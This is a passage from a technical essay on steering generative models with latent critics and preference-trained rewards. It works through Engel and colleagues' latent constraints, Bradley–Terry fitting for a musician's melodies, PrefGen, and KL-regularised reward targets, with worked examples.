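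| Latent dimensions | Average penalty | Mutual information | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

With ten or more dimensions, the first part is close to its ceiling and the second is nearly as large.

The mismatch is much worse for the faces. A setting, σ<sub>x</sub>, controls how much error the face generator allows in each pixel. At σ<sub>x</sub> = 1, random vectors decode to coherent but blurry faces, and some copies change features of the original. At σ<sub>x</sub> = 0.1, the value that did best on the training objective, copies are sharp but random samples look strange. Engel and colleagues report an average penalty of 30 nats at σ<sub>x</sub> = 1 and 600 at σ<sub>x</sub> = 0.1. Even with a million training photographs, mutual information could account for only 14 of those 600 nats, so at least 586 must be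 mismatch.

Precise copying causes this because it requires small clouds. Suppose a latent space has ten dimensions and each cloud is a tenth as wide as the standard distribution in every direction. Each cloud takes up about one ten-billionth of the space, and a million of them fill at most one ten-thousandth of it. The face generator's latent space has 1,024 dimensions, although training leaves many of them nearly unused.

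Holes in the latent space may be a milder problem for melodies, which are sequences like text. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) reports that ordinary variational autoencoders for text had no holes, and that holes appeared only when researchers changed the training to stop the decoder from ignoring its latent vector. This result does not establish whether the musician's generator has holes.

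### The realism critic

Some searches of a latent space can discard invalid results instead of repairing them. Engel and colleagues mention a 2016 project that did this when looking for molecules with desired properties, since standard software can detect invalid molecules. No such software exists for faces, and even if it did, valid random samples would be too rare for this method to work. Engel and colleagues therefore trained a critic D to recognise latent vectors that look like encodings of real photographs, a requirement they call the realism constraint.

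The critic takes a vector and returns a number between 0 and 1. Its loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}[\log D(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}[\log(1-D(z))] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

(The paper prints the expression for failures as −(1 − log D(z)), apparently by mistake. The code that Engel and colleagues released uses the ordinary cross-entropy given here.)

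The first term penalises the critic for rejecting encodings of real photographs, and the second for accepting random vectors. If these were the only terms and both kinds of vector were equally common, the best possible critic would return q(z)/(q(z) + p(z)), which is 0.9 wherever encodings are nine times as dense as random vectors.

A critic trained on those two terms alone can learn a crude boundary, because random vectors are easy to distinguish from encodings. A program searching for high values would then stop just inside the boundary, still far from any real face. The third term prevents this by also training the critic to reject G(z), a random vector that the program has moved towards higher values. As the program gets better at finding places that the critic wrongly accepts, the critic's boundary tightens around the encoded data.

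This is the method behind generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce convincing fakes and another learns to spot them. Here both networks work on latent vectors instead of images. Engel and colleagues trained the critic on moved vectors ten times as often as on raw random ones, because the moved ones are harder to reject. They also added a penalty when the critic's slope departed from 1, which made training more stable.

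A critic that had only memorised the training photographs would be useless for finding new faces, so Engel and colleagues tested theirs on photographs kept out of training. It generally accepted the encodings of those photographs. An older design, the adversarial autoencoder, uses a similar critic while the autoencoder is being trained, to make the encoded data match the standard distribution. The 2017 method can start from a generator that is already trained because it adjusts the random vectors and does not change the encoder.

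Engel and colleagues show the repair in pictures but do not measure image quality. Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025) do measure it, in *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*. They also keep a trained autoencoder fixed and train a critic alongside a network that proposes latent vectors. Their measure is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. On 64-by-64-pixel faces, the distance fell from 48.73 to 38.96, and to 35.90 when the program also used the critic to choose among several candidates. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, it fell from 108.6 to 77.17. An older, simpler method that fits several bell-shaped distributions to the encoded data reached 74.16 on CIFAR-10, so a critic is not the only way to deal with holes.

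### Gradient steps and the actor

Once the critic exists, a program can move a vector in two ways. It can calculate the direction in which the critic's value rises fastest, take a small step that way and repeat, as Engel and colleagues did for 100 steps. Or it can use another network, the actor, which is trained to make the whole move at once. Training the actor takes longer at the start, but afterwards each new output needs only one pass through it.

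For each coordinate of the vector, the actor produces a proposed value δ and a gate g between 0 and 1, and then mixes the old and proposed values:

$$z' = (1-g)\,z + g\,\delta.$$

With a coordinate of 0.5, a proposal of −1.0 and a gate of 0.2, the new value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2. A gate of 0 leaves the coordinate unchanged, so the actor only has to learn what to change.

Its loss has two terms,

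$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}\big[-\log D(G(z)) + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}(G(z),z)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}(z',z) = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma_z^2}\log\big(1+(z'-z)^2\big).$$

The first term is large when the critic gives the moved vector a low rating, so it trains the actor to move vectors to acceptable places. If the loss had only this term, the actor could move every random vector to the same highly rated place, and the user would get nearly the same output each time. This failure is called mode collapse and is common in adversarial networks. The distance penalty discourages it by favoring acceptable places close to where each vector started. Random vectors start in different places, so they tend to end in different places too.

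The logarithm keeps the penalty from ruling out long moves. Before scaling, a shift of 1 in a coordinate adds 0.69 to the penalty and a shift of 10 adds 4.6. With a squared-error penalty, those shifts would add 1 and 100, and the actor would rarely explore beyond its neighbourhood.

The factor in front adjusts the penalty for how much each coordinate affects the decoder's output. σ̄<sub>z</sub> is the average width of the encoder's clouds along a coordinate. Where the clouds are narrow, the output depends on the coordinate's exact value, and where they are wide, the coordinate has little influence. If the clouds are 0.1 wide along one coordinate and 1 wide along another, the penalty for the same shift is a hundred times larger along the first.

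### Ten attributes of a face

To control a face's features as well as its realism, Engel and colleagues gave both networks a list y of ten yes-or-no labels, such as bald, smiling and wearing a hat. The critic D(z, y) is now trained to classify whether a vector could be the encoding of a real face with those labels, and the actor G(z, y) is trained to produce such a vector. The released code also pairs each real encoding with the labels of another photograph and treats that pair as a failure. Without these pairs, the critic could accept every realistic face regardless of the labels.

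The researchers generated faces for the label combinations found in test photographs. They then used a separate network, trained to recognise the attributes from pixels, to check whether the faces had them.

| Faces | Accuracy | F1 score | Average distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real test photographs | 93.6% | 0.895 | – |
| Actor without distance penalty | 94.2% | 0.906 | 80.7 |
| Small actor without distance penalty | 92.6% | 0.870 | 58.9 |
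| Actor with distance penalty (λ = 0.1) | 92.8% | 0.874 | 17.0 |

Accuracy can be misleadingly high when an attribute is rare. Most faces are not bald, for example, so "not bald" is usually right. The F1 score accounts for both missed attributes and false detections, and the four rows rank in the same order by F1 as by accuracy.

The classifier scored the first actor's faces higher than real photographs. Engel and colleagues suggest that the actor exaggerated the attributes, producing faces with more distinctive features than real people have. A high score therefore does not mean that a face looks natural.

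The distance penalty lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and cut the distance moved by almost four fifths. In the published pictures, changing one attribute at a time altered less of the rest of the face when the penalty was on. Faces from different starting vectors were also somewhat more varied, which suggests that the penalty counteracts mode collapse, but the faces looked a little less realistic and their attributes were less prominent. The researchers judged variety and realism by eye, so the evidence for these effects is weaker than for accuracy.

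An earlier system, IcGAN, reached 86.0% on 18 attributes, but it used a different set of labels, and Engel and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly.

For editing an existing photograph, the researchers preferred gradient steps. They trained a separate critic to predict the labels from a latent vector, then adjusted the photograph's encoding until the scores from both the attribute critic and the realism critic passed a threshold. The person was still recognisable in the result. An actor trained without the distance penalty gave photographs the right attributes but turned the subject into someone else. Adding the penalty could have prevented this, but the actor would have needed retraining for each new balance between realism, attributes and distance. With gradient steps, the researchers could change the balance immediately.

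They still had to choose the stopping points. In the released code, an edit stops when the realism critic's output exceeds 0.3 and the attribute prediction exceeds a threshold between 0.999 and 0.99999, depending on the attribute. The musician's tool would need similar thresholds for conditions where nobody has tuned them by hand.

The large actor and critic, with four layers of 2,048 units in each network, needed about 96 times less computation per training step than the generator, an autoencoder. The small pair, with three layers of 256 units in each, needed about 2,884 times less, and its accuracy was only 1.6 points lower. The small actor moved vectors a shorter distance even without a penalty, apparently because it could only learn simpler, more local moves.

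These ratios are for a single step, so the total saving also depends on the number of steps. The demonstration code runs 200,000 steps for the autoencoder and 200,000 for the actor and critic. By the estimate in its notes, training all three takes about a day on one graphics card. Most of that time would be spent on the autoencoder, which needs training only once.

### Rules in place of labels

The face experiments relied on labels for the training photographs. The musician has no labelled melodies, but Engel and colleagues found that they could do without labels if a program could score the generator's output. The generator then supplies its own training examples. The procedure repeats these steps:

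1. Take a latent vector, either random or already moved by the actor.
2. Decode it into a melody x.
3. Compute the reward c(x), a number from 0 to 1.
4. Adjust the critic so that its prediction for the vector fits c(x) better.
5. Adjust the actor so that it moves random vectors to places with higher predictions, subject to the distance penalty.

The critic's loss for one melody is

$$-\,c(x)\log D(z) - (1-c(x))\log(1-D(z)).$$

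The same vector can decode to different melodies, because the decoder gives probabilities for each note and the program draws from them. Suppose that three draws from one vector receive rewards of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Added together, their losses are smallest when D(z) is 0.8, the average. With enough draws the critic therefore approaches the expected reward,

$$D(z) \approx \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x|z)}[c(x)].$$

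The critic and the actor are no longer trained against each other. When the critic learned realism, every vector that the actor moved counted as a failure. Here, each moved vector gets the reward for its melody, so the critic learns more about the regions the actor moves vectors into and can guide the actor better.

The reward must stay between 0 and 1 for this loss to work. If c(x) were 2, the loss would fall without limit as D(z) approached 1, so it would have no minimum. Bradley–Terry scores are unbounded, so replacing c(x) with a reward model requires choosing how to map its scores into this range.

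The substitution is possible because neither the decoder nor the reward needs to be differentiable. A differentiable function has a slope that shows how its value responds to small changes in its input. A melody is a series of separate choices, and a tiny change to the latent vector usually leaves every note as it was. A rule that counts notes then returns the same number as before, which gives no direction for improving the actor. The critic is a smooth function of the vector, so it has a useful slope, and the actor is trained on this slope alone. The reward could therefore come from any program, including a network fitted to human judgements.

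### Melodies in C major

Engel and colleagues tested this by training one actor on their C major rule alone and another on both that rule and their 192-note rule. The percentages give the share of melodies that satisfied the rule completely.

| Melodies | Average pitch reward | All notes in C major | Average density reward | At least 192 notes | Mean squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.579 | 0.43% | 0.417 | 0.04% | – |
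| Actor for C major | 0.991 | 70.8% | 0.459 | 0.01% | 0.015 |
| Actor for both rules | 0.982 | 62.4% | 0.985 | 84.9% | 0.039 |

In the random melodies, 57.9% of the notes were in the C major scale. This is about the share expected from a generator that writes in every key equally often, since the scale contains seven of the twelve notes in an octave, or 58.3%. The first actor raised the share to 99.1% and barely changed the number of notes.

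A melody fails the rule if it has even one wrong note. Among the 29.2% of melodies that failed, an average of about 3% of the notes were wrong, or roughly three notes in a melody of average length (88 notes). The form of the loss may explain why these few notes are hard to correct. Raising the critic's prediction from 0.97 to 1 lowers the first term of the actor's loss by only 0.03, and the distance penalty may cancel that gain.

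Engel and colleagues do not report how often the second actor satisfied both rules at once, but given the separate rates, it must have been between 47.3% and 62.4% of the time. A program that discards the failures would therefore need to generate about two melodies for each success, instead of the hundreds of thousands needed when filtering random melodies. Imperfect steering can still be useful, because a filter can remove the remaining failures with little computation.

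The vectors did not have to move far. A mean squared shift of 0.015 changes a typical coordinate by about 0.12, whereas the coordinates of random vectors have a standard deviation of 1. With both rules together, the change is about 0.2. Magenta, the Google research project on machine learning and art that this work was part of, notes that its published example kept the general contour of the original melody, and attributes this to training the actor to choose the closest point that satisfies the constraint.

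Before settling on these small moves, the actor alternated during training between making long moves, which found new high-scoring regions, and shortening them to reach the nearest parts of those regions. It eventually reached places that scored well and were close to the starting points.

These results show that the actor learned to satisfy the rules, but not that the melodies were still good. Engel and colleagues published audio examples but no listening test. The melody experiment also had no separate realism critic to detect bad melodies that satisfy the rules, such as the endlessly repeated middle C. Such extreme results are unlikely because the actor made only small shifts from vectors that already decoded to ordinary melodies. The distance penalty would offer less protection if a constraint required larger shifts.

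### What the rule-based method takes for granted

A formula can score large numbers of melodies with very little computation. Magenta says that learning a rule took about 100 training steps. If the formula scored 100 melodies at each step, it would score 10,000 in total. The musician would need about 89 hours to hear them all once, so she cannot replace the formula directly. A reward model fitted to a much smaller number of her answers could score all 10,000, but the critic would then learn the reward model's mistakes along with her taste.

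A formula also let the researchers check every success. If the critic rated a region too highly, the actor would move vectors there, the formula would give the decoded melodies low rewards, and training on those rewards would correct the critic. A learned reward can correct the critic only where the reward is accurate.

The conditions were also favourable. The face dataset came with 40 labelled attributes, and Engel and colleagues kept the ten most visible because many of the others had little connection to changes in the images. The two musical rules depend on which notes occur and how many there are. "Melodies I would use" may depend on subtler relations between phrases, and if the latent space doesn't separate melodies by those relations, a critic can't learn the constraint from latent vectors, however many answers it is trained on. A constraint also can't extend what the generator can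 produce, so if the generator never produces the kind of melody she wants, the actor can't find one.

The generators dated from 2017 and produced faces of 64 by 64 pixels and melodies with one note at a time. Engel and colleagues expected the method to work with more powerful decoders but did not test any. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that diffusion models avoid holes by construction, because their noising process is designed to end in the same distribution from which generation starts. They therefore largely remove the original need for a realism critic. Magenta pointed out in 2019 that many other models, including its own Music Transformer, have no latent variables to constrain.

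## Training the latent critic on human judgements

Engel and colleagues left open how a user's comparisons would take the place of the formula. The parts of their method and of Christiano and colleagues' fit together like this:

1. Draw latent vectors, some at random and some that the actor has already moved, and decode each into a melody.
2. Play the musician two of the melodies and record which she prefers.
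3. Fit a scoring function r(z), which takes the latent vector as its input, to all her answers so far.
4. Train the actor to move random vectors towards higher scores, subject to the realism constraint and the distance penalty.
5. Return to step 1.

Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with latent vectors in place of clips. If z<sup>+</sup> is the vector of the melody she preferred and z<sup>−</sup> the vector of the other one, the loss is

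$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\sum_{(z^+,\,z^-)} \log\,\text{logistic}\big(r(z^+) - r(z^-)\big).$$

In step 4 the actor G minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}\big[-r(G(z)) - \lambda_{\text{real}}\log D(G(z)) + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}(G(z),z)\big],$$

where D is the realism critic and the two λs set how much realism and closeness count against a higher score.

Here one network is both the reward model and the critic. The alternative is to train a reward model on the melodies themselves and then train a separate critic to predict the reward model's scores from latent vectors. That takes more training, but the reward model can score melodies that did not come from the generator, and it can start from a network that already represents music well.

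### One round in two dimensions

Suppose latent vectors have only two coordinates and the score is a weighted sum, r(z) = w·z = w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub>. Both weights start at zero, so every melody scores 0 and the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The musician hears the melodies at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and prefers the first.

The loss depends on the difference between the two vectors, d = (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). Its gradient is

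$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}_r = -\big(1-\text{logistic}(w\cdot d)\big)\,d = -0.5\,(1,-1) = (-0.5,\ 0.5).$$

A gradient step of size 1 subtracts this from the weights, giving w = (0.5, −0.5). The melody she preferred now scores 0.5 and the other −0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance of her answer rises from 0.5 to 0.731. A second step on the same answer would change the weights less, because the prediction is already closer to her answer, and would raise the chance to 0.823.

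The new weights can now improve a melody she hasn't heard. Take the vector z = (0.2, 0.4), which scores −0.1. With a simple quadratic penalty instead of the logarithmic one, the best new position z′ maximises

$$w\cdot z' - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z'-z\rVert^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z' = z + \frac{w}{\lambda}.$$

With λ = 1, the vector moves to (0.7, −0.1) and its score rises by 0.5 to 0.4. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that gain into a 62% chance that she prefers the new melody to the original. With λ = 5, the gain is only 0.1 and the chance is 52%. With λ = 0.1, the vector moves to (5.2, −4.6) and the predicted chance is over 99%, but this prediction is unreliable. Only about one random vector in 30 billion lies that far from the centre, so the decoder saw almost no examples from that region in training. The realism term in the actor's loss is meant to prevent such moves.

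Under this score every vector moves by the same amount, w/λ, so the distances between melodies stay the same. This is much like the older method of adding an average "attribute vector", except that the direction is learned from comparisons. A neural network can learn a score whose slope varies, so it can move a lullaby and a march in different directions, but it needs more comparisons.

### What changes without a formula

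After the single answer above, moving a vector along (1, 1) still does not change its score, because the two melodies did not differ in that direction. Another comparison would fix this in two dimensions, but the musician's generator has 512 dimensions. A weighted sum over them has 512 weights, and the 56 comparisons made in an hour can adjust those weights along at most 56 directions.

Suppose her taste follows a single direction in that space and the system plays her random pairs. Even if she never makes a mistake, a step along the best direction the system could learn in an hour would typically move a melody only about a third as far towards what she wants as an equal step in the right direction (√(56/512) ≈ 0.33). Covering every direction would take at least 512 comparisons, or more than nine hours. The system may do better in practice, because variational autoencoders tend to leave many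 coordinates nearly unused.

Her answers are also less reliable than a formula's scores. If she had picked the wrong melody in the worked round, the weights would have been (−0.5, 0.5) and the actor would have moved every vector the wrong way. A rule-based critic is trained on so many scored melodies that a few odd ones hardly matter, but with only 56 answers, a single mistake has more effect. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random would help, as would averaging several scoring functions.

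Corrections also come more slowly because there is no formula to check the actor's moves. An overrated region keeps its high score until the musician hears a melody from it and rejects it. Step 1 therefore includes vectors that the actor has already moved. If the musician compared only random melodies, the scoring function would have no training data from the regions where the actor uses it.

The last difference is that r(z) has no upper limit. When Engel and colleagues edited photographs, they gave the attribute critic a weight of 1 and the realism critic a weight of 0.1. Both critics output probabilities, so there was little left to gain from either one once its output was close to 1. Raising a Bradley–Terry score, however, always brings further benefit. The score's scale also depends on how consistently the musician answers. If more consistent answers doubled the gaps between scores, the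 pull towards high scores would also double, halving the relative weight of the realism constraint.

Rescaling the scores to a fixed spread after each fit would keep the balance steady. To make the benefit of a higher score level off, the system could replace r(z) with logistic(r(z) − b), which is 0.88 for a score 2 above b and 0.98 for a score 4 above it. But choosing b means deciding where "acceptable" begins, which can't be inferred from comparisons. The system could avoid choosing b by training the actor on logistic(r(G(z)) − r(z)), the predicted chance that she prefers the moved melody to the one it started from. However, this only rewards improvement, and a bad melody can improve a lot and still be one she would never use.

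### A critic trained on facial expressions

The sketching experiment by Jaques and colleagues is the closest test of a latent critic trained on people's reactions. They used Sketch RNN, a variational autoencoder that turns a vector of 128 numbers into a line drawing of something familiar, such as a cat or a crab. A web page showed viewers the drawings while a webcam recorded their faces, so they did not have to press any buttons to give feedback. An existing network measured how strongly each face expressed amusement, contentment, sadness, concentration and other states.

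The researchers first ran a pilot to find out which expressions meant that someone liked a drawing. Seven people looked at 30 sketches in total and rated their quality. Ratings rose with contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55), and fell with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). In the main experiment, the researchers measured each reaction against that viewer's average expression, because some people look gloomier than others at rest.

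The critic learned to predict these intensities from the latent vector. The actor then learned to move random vectors to where the critic predicted more amusement and contentment and less concentration and sadness. The actor used the same kind of gate as Engel and colleagues', but its published loss contains only the critic's term, with no realism critic or distance penalty. Each kind of object had only 63 to 69 sketches, fewer than the number of coordinates in a vector.

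The researchers used comparisons only at the end, as a test. In a blind trial, 79 people preferred steered sketches to unsteered ones 61.6% of the time. The researchers collected 4,692 ratings but reported the outcome of only 4,613. The win rate corresponds to an average Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.47, close to the gain from the moderate move in the worked round. In a separate trial with 76 people and 536 sketches, steered sketches evoked significantly more amusement and less sadness. Contentment and concentration also changed in the hoped-for direction, but not significantly.

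The reported p-value for the preference result, below 0.0001, somewhat overstates the certainty because it was calculated as if every choice were independent, although people made an average of 59 choices each. Still, a 62% preference is substantial for so little data, and is good evidence that a critic can learn something useful about people's reactions from a few dozen examples.

This result is weaker evidence that a critic can learn one person's taste, because the critic pooled the reactions of 28 people and could only learn what they had in common. Steered drawings of cats had larger, smiling faces with whiskers. The unsteered drawings of rhinoceroses often looked nothing like a rhinoceros, and some were no better than scribbles, so part of the gain came from making drawings recognisable, which nearly every viewer wants. The musician's generator already writes competent melodies, so she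 wants the critic to learn the part of her taste that other people may not share.

Facial expressions were also a noisy signal. People smiled at the idea of a computer making drawings and at themselves on the webcam, and one viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. Jaques and colleagues also cite research showing that people tend to smile when frustrated.

Expressions also drifted over a session. The more sketches someone had already seen, the sadder their expression (a correlation of 0.25) and the less they concentrated (−0.16). A drawing shown late would tend to get a worse sadness score than the same drawing shown early, and the critic would wrongly attribute the difference to the drawing. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the musician judges both melodies at about the same point in the session, so tiredness cancels out if it lowers her opinion of both equally. Comparisons do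 not correct for changes in her taste during the session.

### PrefGen: comparisons with an ideal point

*PrefGen* (Helbling, Rozell and colleagues, 2023) uses comparisons to steer a generator. The system edits pictures of faces made by StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. The user repeatedly chooses between two faces until the system can estimate what they have in mind. It adjusts two to four attributes, such as a face's apparent age and the direction it is looking, rather than searching the whole latent space. A separately trained network converts the chosen attributes into a latent vector. The researchers also defined attributes such as "anger" and "red hair" with text prompts, using CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a description.

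PrefGen assumes that the user has an ideal point, which is the combination of attributes she likes best, and that she tends to prefer whichever face is closer to it. If the ideal is a, the probability that she prefers the face with attributes a<sup>+</sup> to the one with attributes a<sup>−</sup> is

$$p = \text{logistic}\Big(k\big(\lVert a-a^-\rVert^2 - \lVert a-a^+\rVert^2\big)\Big),$$

where k is larger for a more consistent user. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a particular score, −k times the squared distance from the ideal. The score has a highest point, so a search that climbs it comes to a stop, whereas the weighted sum in the worked round keeps rising forever.

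Suppose that age runs from 0 to 1 and k is 10, the value used in the main experiments. A user compares faces at 0.2 and 0.6 and prefers the younger one. She would give this answer 92% of the time if her ideal age were 0.1, but only 8% of the time if it were 0.7, so the answer multiplies the odds of 0.1 over 0.7 by eleven. PrefGen starts by treating all combinations of attributes as equally likely, updates these probabilities after every answer, and uses the average of the resulting distribution as its estimate of the user's ideal. Helbling and colleagues compare the process to a binary search in several dimensions. PrefGen also chooses each pair so that the answer will cut the remaining uncertainty roughly in half.

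The main experiment searched for a target age and left-right angle in 20 trials of 30 questions each. The baseline was a neural network adapted from *Constrained Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation* (2019), in which the user gives the generator instructions of the form "more like image A than image B".

| Method | Random guesses that beat the estimate | Answers consistent with the estimate |
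|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 13.3% | 83.8% |
| PrefGen, random questions | 5.7% | 97.2% |
| PrefGen, best of many sampled questions | 0.15% | 98.5% |
| PrefGen, question calculated directly | 0.003% | 99.8% |

The middle column gives the share of randomly drawn attribute combinations that lay closer to the target than the method's estimate did. By this measure, choosing the questions well mattered most by far. The paper also reports squared errors, on which PrefGen with random questions does worse than the baseline (0.189 against 0.059). This may be a misprint, because it conflicts with the other two measures and with the paper's statement that all versions of PrefGen did better.

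A program, not people, answered every question by choosing the face closer to the target, and in the main experiment it never made a mistake. Helbling and colleagues defend this by arguing that people can interpret the attributes and that earlier research supports using comparisons to model preferences. They also tested noisy answers, and accuracy fell gradually, but they retuned k at each noise level with about 1,000 simulated examples. The musician would have to estimate her own consistency from far fewer answers.

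PrefGen learns quickly because it only has to locate a point in a few dimensions. Thirty well-chosen questions can do this very precisely in two dimensions, and results were similar in four. But someone first has to name the attributes, which the musician cannot do. A single ideal point may not suit her either. If she would use both sparse, slow melodies and busy, fast ones, their average could be a moderately busy melody that she has no use for.

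### Searching a smaller space

Researchers can also compress the latent space automatically instead of naming attributes. Zhou and colleagues did this for melodies by training a second autoencoder with four dimensions on 284 two-bar fragments from ten songs. Their scoring function is a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on the assumption that nearby vectors have similar scores. It gives an uncertainty with each estimate, and Bayesian optimisation uses both to choose what to try next. The approach suits small amounts of data but tends to work badly above about 20 dimensions.

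In each round, their system calculates one promising new vector and takes three points on the path from the user's current favourite to that vector. The user therefore hears candidates that range from familiar to different. Two novices tried the system. One said this range made choosing easier, and the other wanted to set how adventurous the suggestions were. The second novice used the search eight times while writing a 32-bar melody in two and a half hours. If she completed the 20 rounds per search that the researchers asked for, rounds averaged under a minute, including the time she spent composing by hand.

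After choosing a candidate, the user can also change its notes, which gives the system information that a comparison can't express. The system encodes the edited melody and records it as better than everything else she heard in that round. Correcting two bad notes might be quicker for her than waiting for the generator to remove them, and it would show much more precisely what was wrong.

Other projects also reduce the search. *Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search* (2019) gives the user a slider that moves through one small part of an image generator's latent space at a time. *SwipeGANSpace* (2024) keeps the directions in which StyleGAN's vectors vary most and uses the user's answers to paired comparisons to choose which one to explore at each step.

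Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* that how a design space is compressed can matter more than how much. Their program draws car wheels from nine parameters, but only 30,502 of 2.45 million combinations (1.2%) passed checks on shape and simulated strength. They trained an autoencoder with a five-dimensional latent space on only those designs. Forty people then tried to match ten target wheels in the latent space and ten in the original one, making 20 choices among four wheels for each target. They got significantly closer to the targets in the latent space, and more of the wheels suggested there were valid designs.

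In a simulation, the same compression did worse than the original nine parameters when the researchers trained it on all the combinations, including the invalid ones. Removing bad designs beforehand serves the same purpose as the realism constraint on a latent critic, and this result is strong evidence that excluding them is worthwhile. Each invalid wheel shown to a person makes their answer less informative. Owaki and colleagues also warn that screening can exclude unconventional designs that someone would have valued. A realism critic trained on existing melodies could likewise exclude unusual melodies that a musician wants.

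Choices among four are efficient when people can take in all four at a glance, as in the wheel study, where participants needed about 5.5 seconds per choice. Four 16-bar melodies take 128 seconds to hear, twice as long as a pair. A choice among four carries at most two bits of information and a choice between two carries at most one, so the maximum information per minute of listening is the same.

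Adjusting features inside a generative model's network can work better than searching its latent space. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had people guide a diffusion model towards a target image over 50 rounds. In each round, people chose the best of four images, or several if they seemed equally good. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the final images had a similarity to the target of 0.80 when the system searched a 100-dimensional slice of the latent space, and 0.94 when it adjusted features inside the network with a small set of geometric distortions. The full latent space has around 16,000 dimensions, so a 100-dimensional slice may not contain the change a person wants.

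In both 2026 studies, people worked towards a target that the researchers could check, which makes the results easy to measure. But someone matching a wheel already knows what the right answer looks like. The musician finds out what she wants partly by hearing the suggestions, so her early and late answers may conflict. In these search experiments, only the two novices in Zhou and colleagues' pilot clearly worked as she does.

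### Repeating the loop

These searches update their estimates after every answer, but each ends with a single output. The musician wants a constraint that improves everything the generator makes, and the last step of the combined algorithm assumes that further rounds will keep improving it. Lampinen, So and colleagues (2017) tested something similar in *Improving image generative models with human interactions*, which was inspired by Christiano and colleagues and came out a few months before Engel and colleagues' paper.

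The researchers began with a generative adversarial network that drew small landscapes. They trained a scoring network to predict from an image how often users would react to it positively, then retrained the generator for 50,000 steps to raise the predicted rate. Unlike a latent constraint, this method scores images instead of latent vectors and changes the generator itself. Despite the paper's title, the users were simulated, using formulas based on features such as how red an image was or how strongly it activated certain parts of another image-recognition network.

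In their simulation, Lampinen and colleagues assumed 1,000 images with 1,000 views each, so the random error in an image's score was at most 1.6 percentage points, far less than in any data the musician could supply. With data this clean, one round of training raised the true score for most of the formulas, though the gains were smaller for the more complex ones. The generator's images also became less varied, because the researchers had given the predicted score a very high weight. The distance penalty in the combined algorithm is meant to limit this loss of variety.

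Lampinen and colleagues then tried a second round with some of the formulas, updating the scoring network with images from the improved generator. Scores rose again for every formula based on simple visual features, though by less than in the first round, but fell for many of those based on complex features. The researchers thought better settings might help, but the result suggests that repeating the loop can undo earlier progress, even with a million simulated views. A musician's taste is probably closer to the complex features than to the simple ones.

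A higher score did not always mean a better picture. One formula scored an image by how strongly the recognition network classified it as a magpie. Lampinen and colleagues thought that training on this score would almost certainly not make the landscapes look more like magpies to a person, even when the network's response increased.

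## Steering diffusion and language models with a learned reward, and how they exploit it

The actor that Engel and colleagues trained works in a compact latent space, which most current generators lack. Other methods can raise a learned score in diffusion and language models. Some retrain the generator, and others search for a high-scoring output for each request. Most of these methods target the same distribution of outputs.

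### The target these methods share

Suppose the original generator produces output x with probability p<sub>0</sub>(x), and a reward model gives it the score r(x). A steered generator p should have a high average score without drifting far from the original, so the usual objective is to maximise

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0).$$

The second term is the divergence penalty, and β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, give the distribution that maximises this objective:

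$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

To see why, solve this formula for the score, which gives r(x) = β log(p\*(x)/p<sub>0</sub>(x)) + β log Z. Substituting that into J and collecting terms leaves

$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term is the same for every p. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J is highest when p = p\*.

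Suppose the musician's generator writes only three melodies. It writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the original probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to 2.15. Dividing by that total gives the new probabilities:

| | A | B | C | Average score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
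| Original generator | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 5 | 54% | 33% | 13% | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| β = 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.2% | 5% | 95% | 1.94 | 2.02 |

A generator that always wrote C would have an average score of 2, but its divergence would be log(1/0.1) = 2.3. At β = 1, its J would be −0.3, which is worse than the unchanged generator's 0.5 and the reweighted distribution's 0.77.

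Bradley–Terry scores fit this formula well. They have no natural zero, but this doesn't matter because adding a constant to every score multiplies the exponentials and Z by the same factor, leaving the probabilities unchanged. With β = 1, a gap of 1 means that the musician prefers B to A 2.7 times as often as the reverse, and the formula makes B 2.7 times more common relative to A. But the formula never excludes a melody, so A still makes up 28% of the output even if she would never use it.

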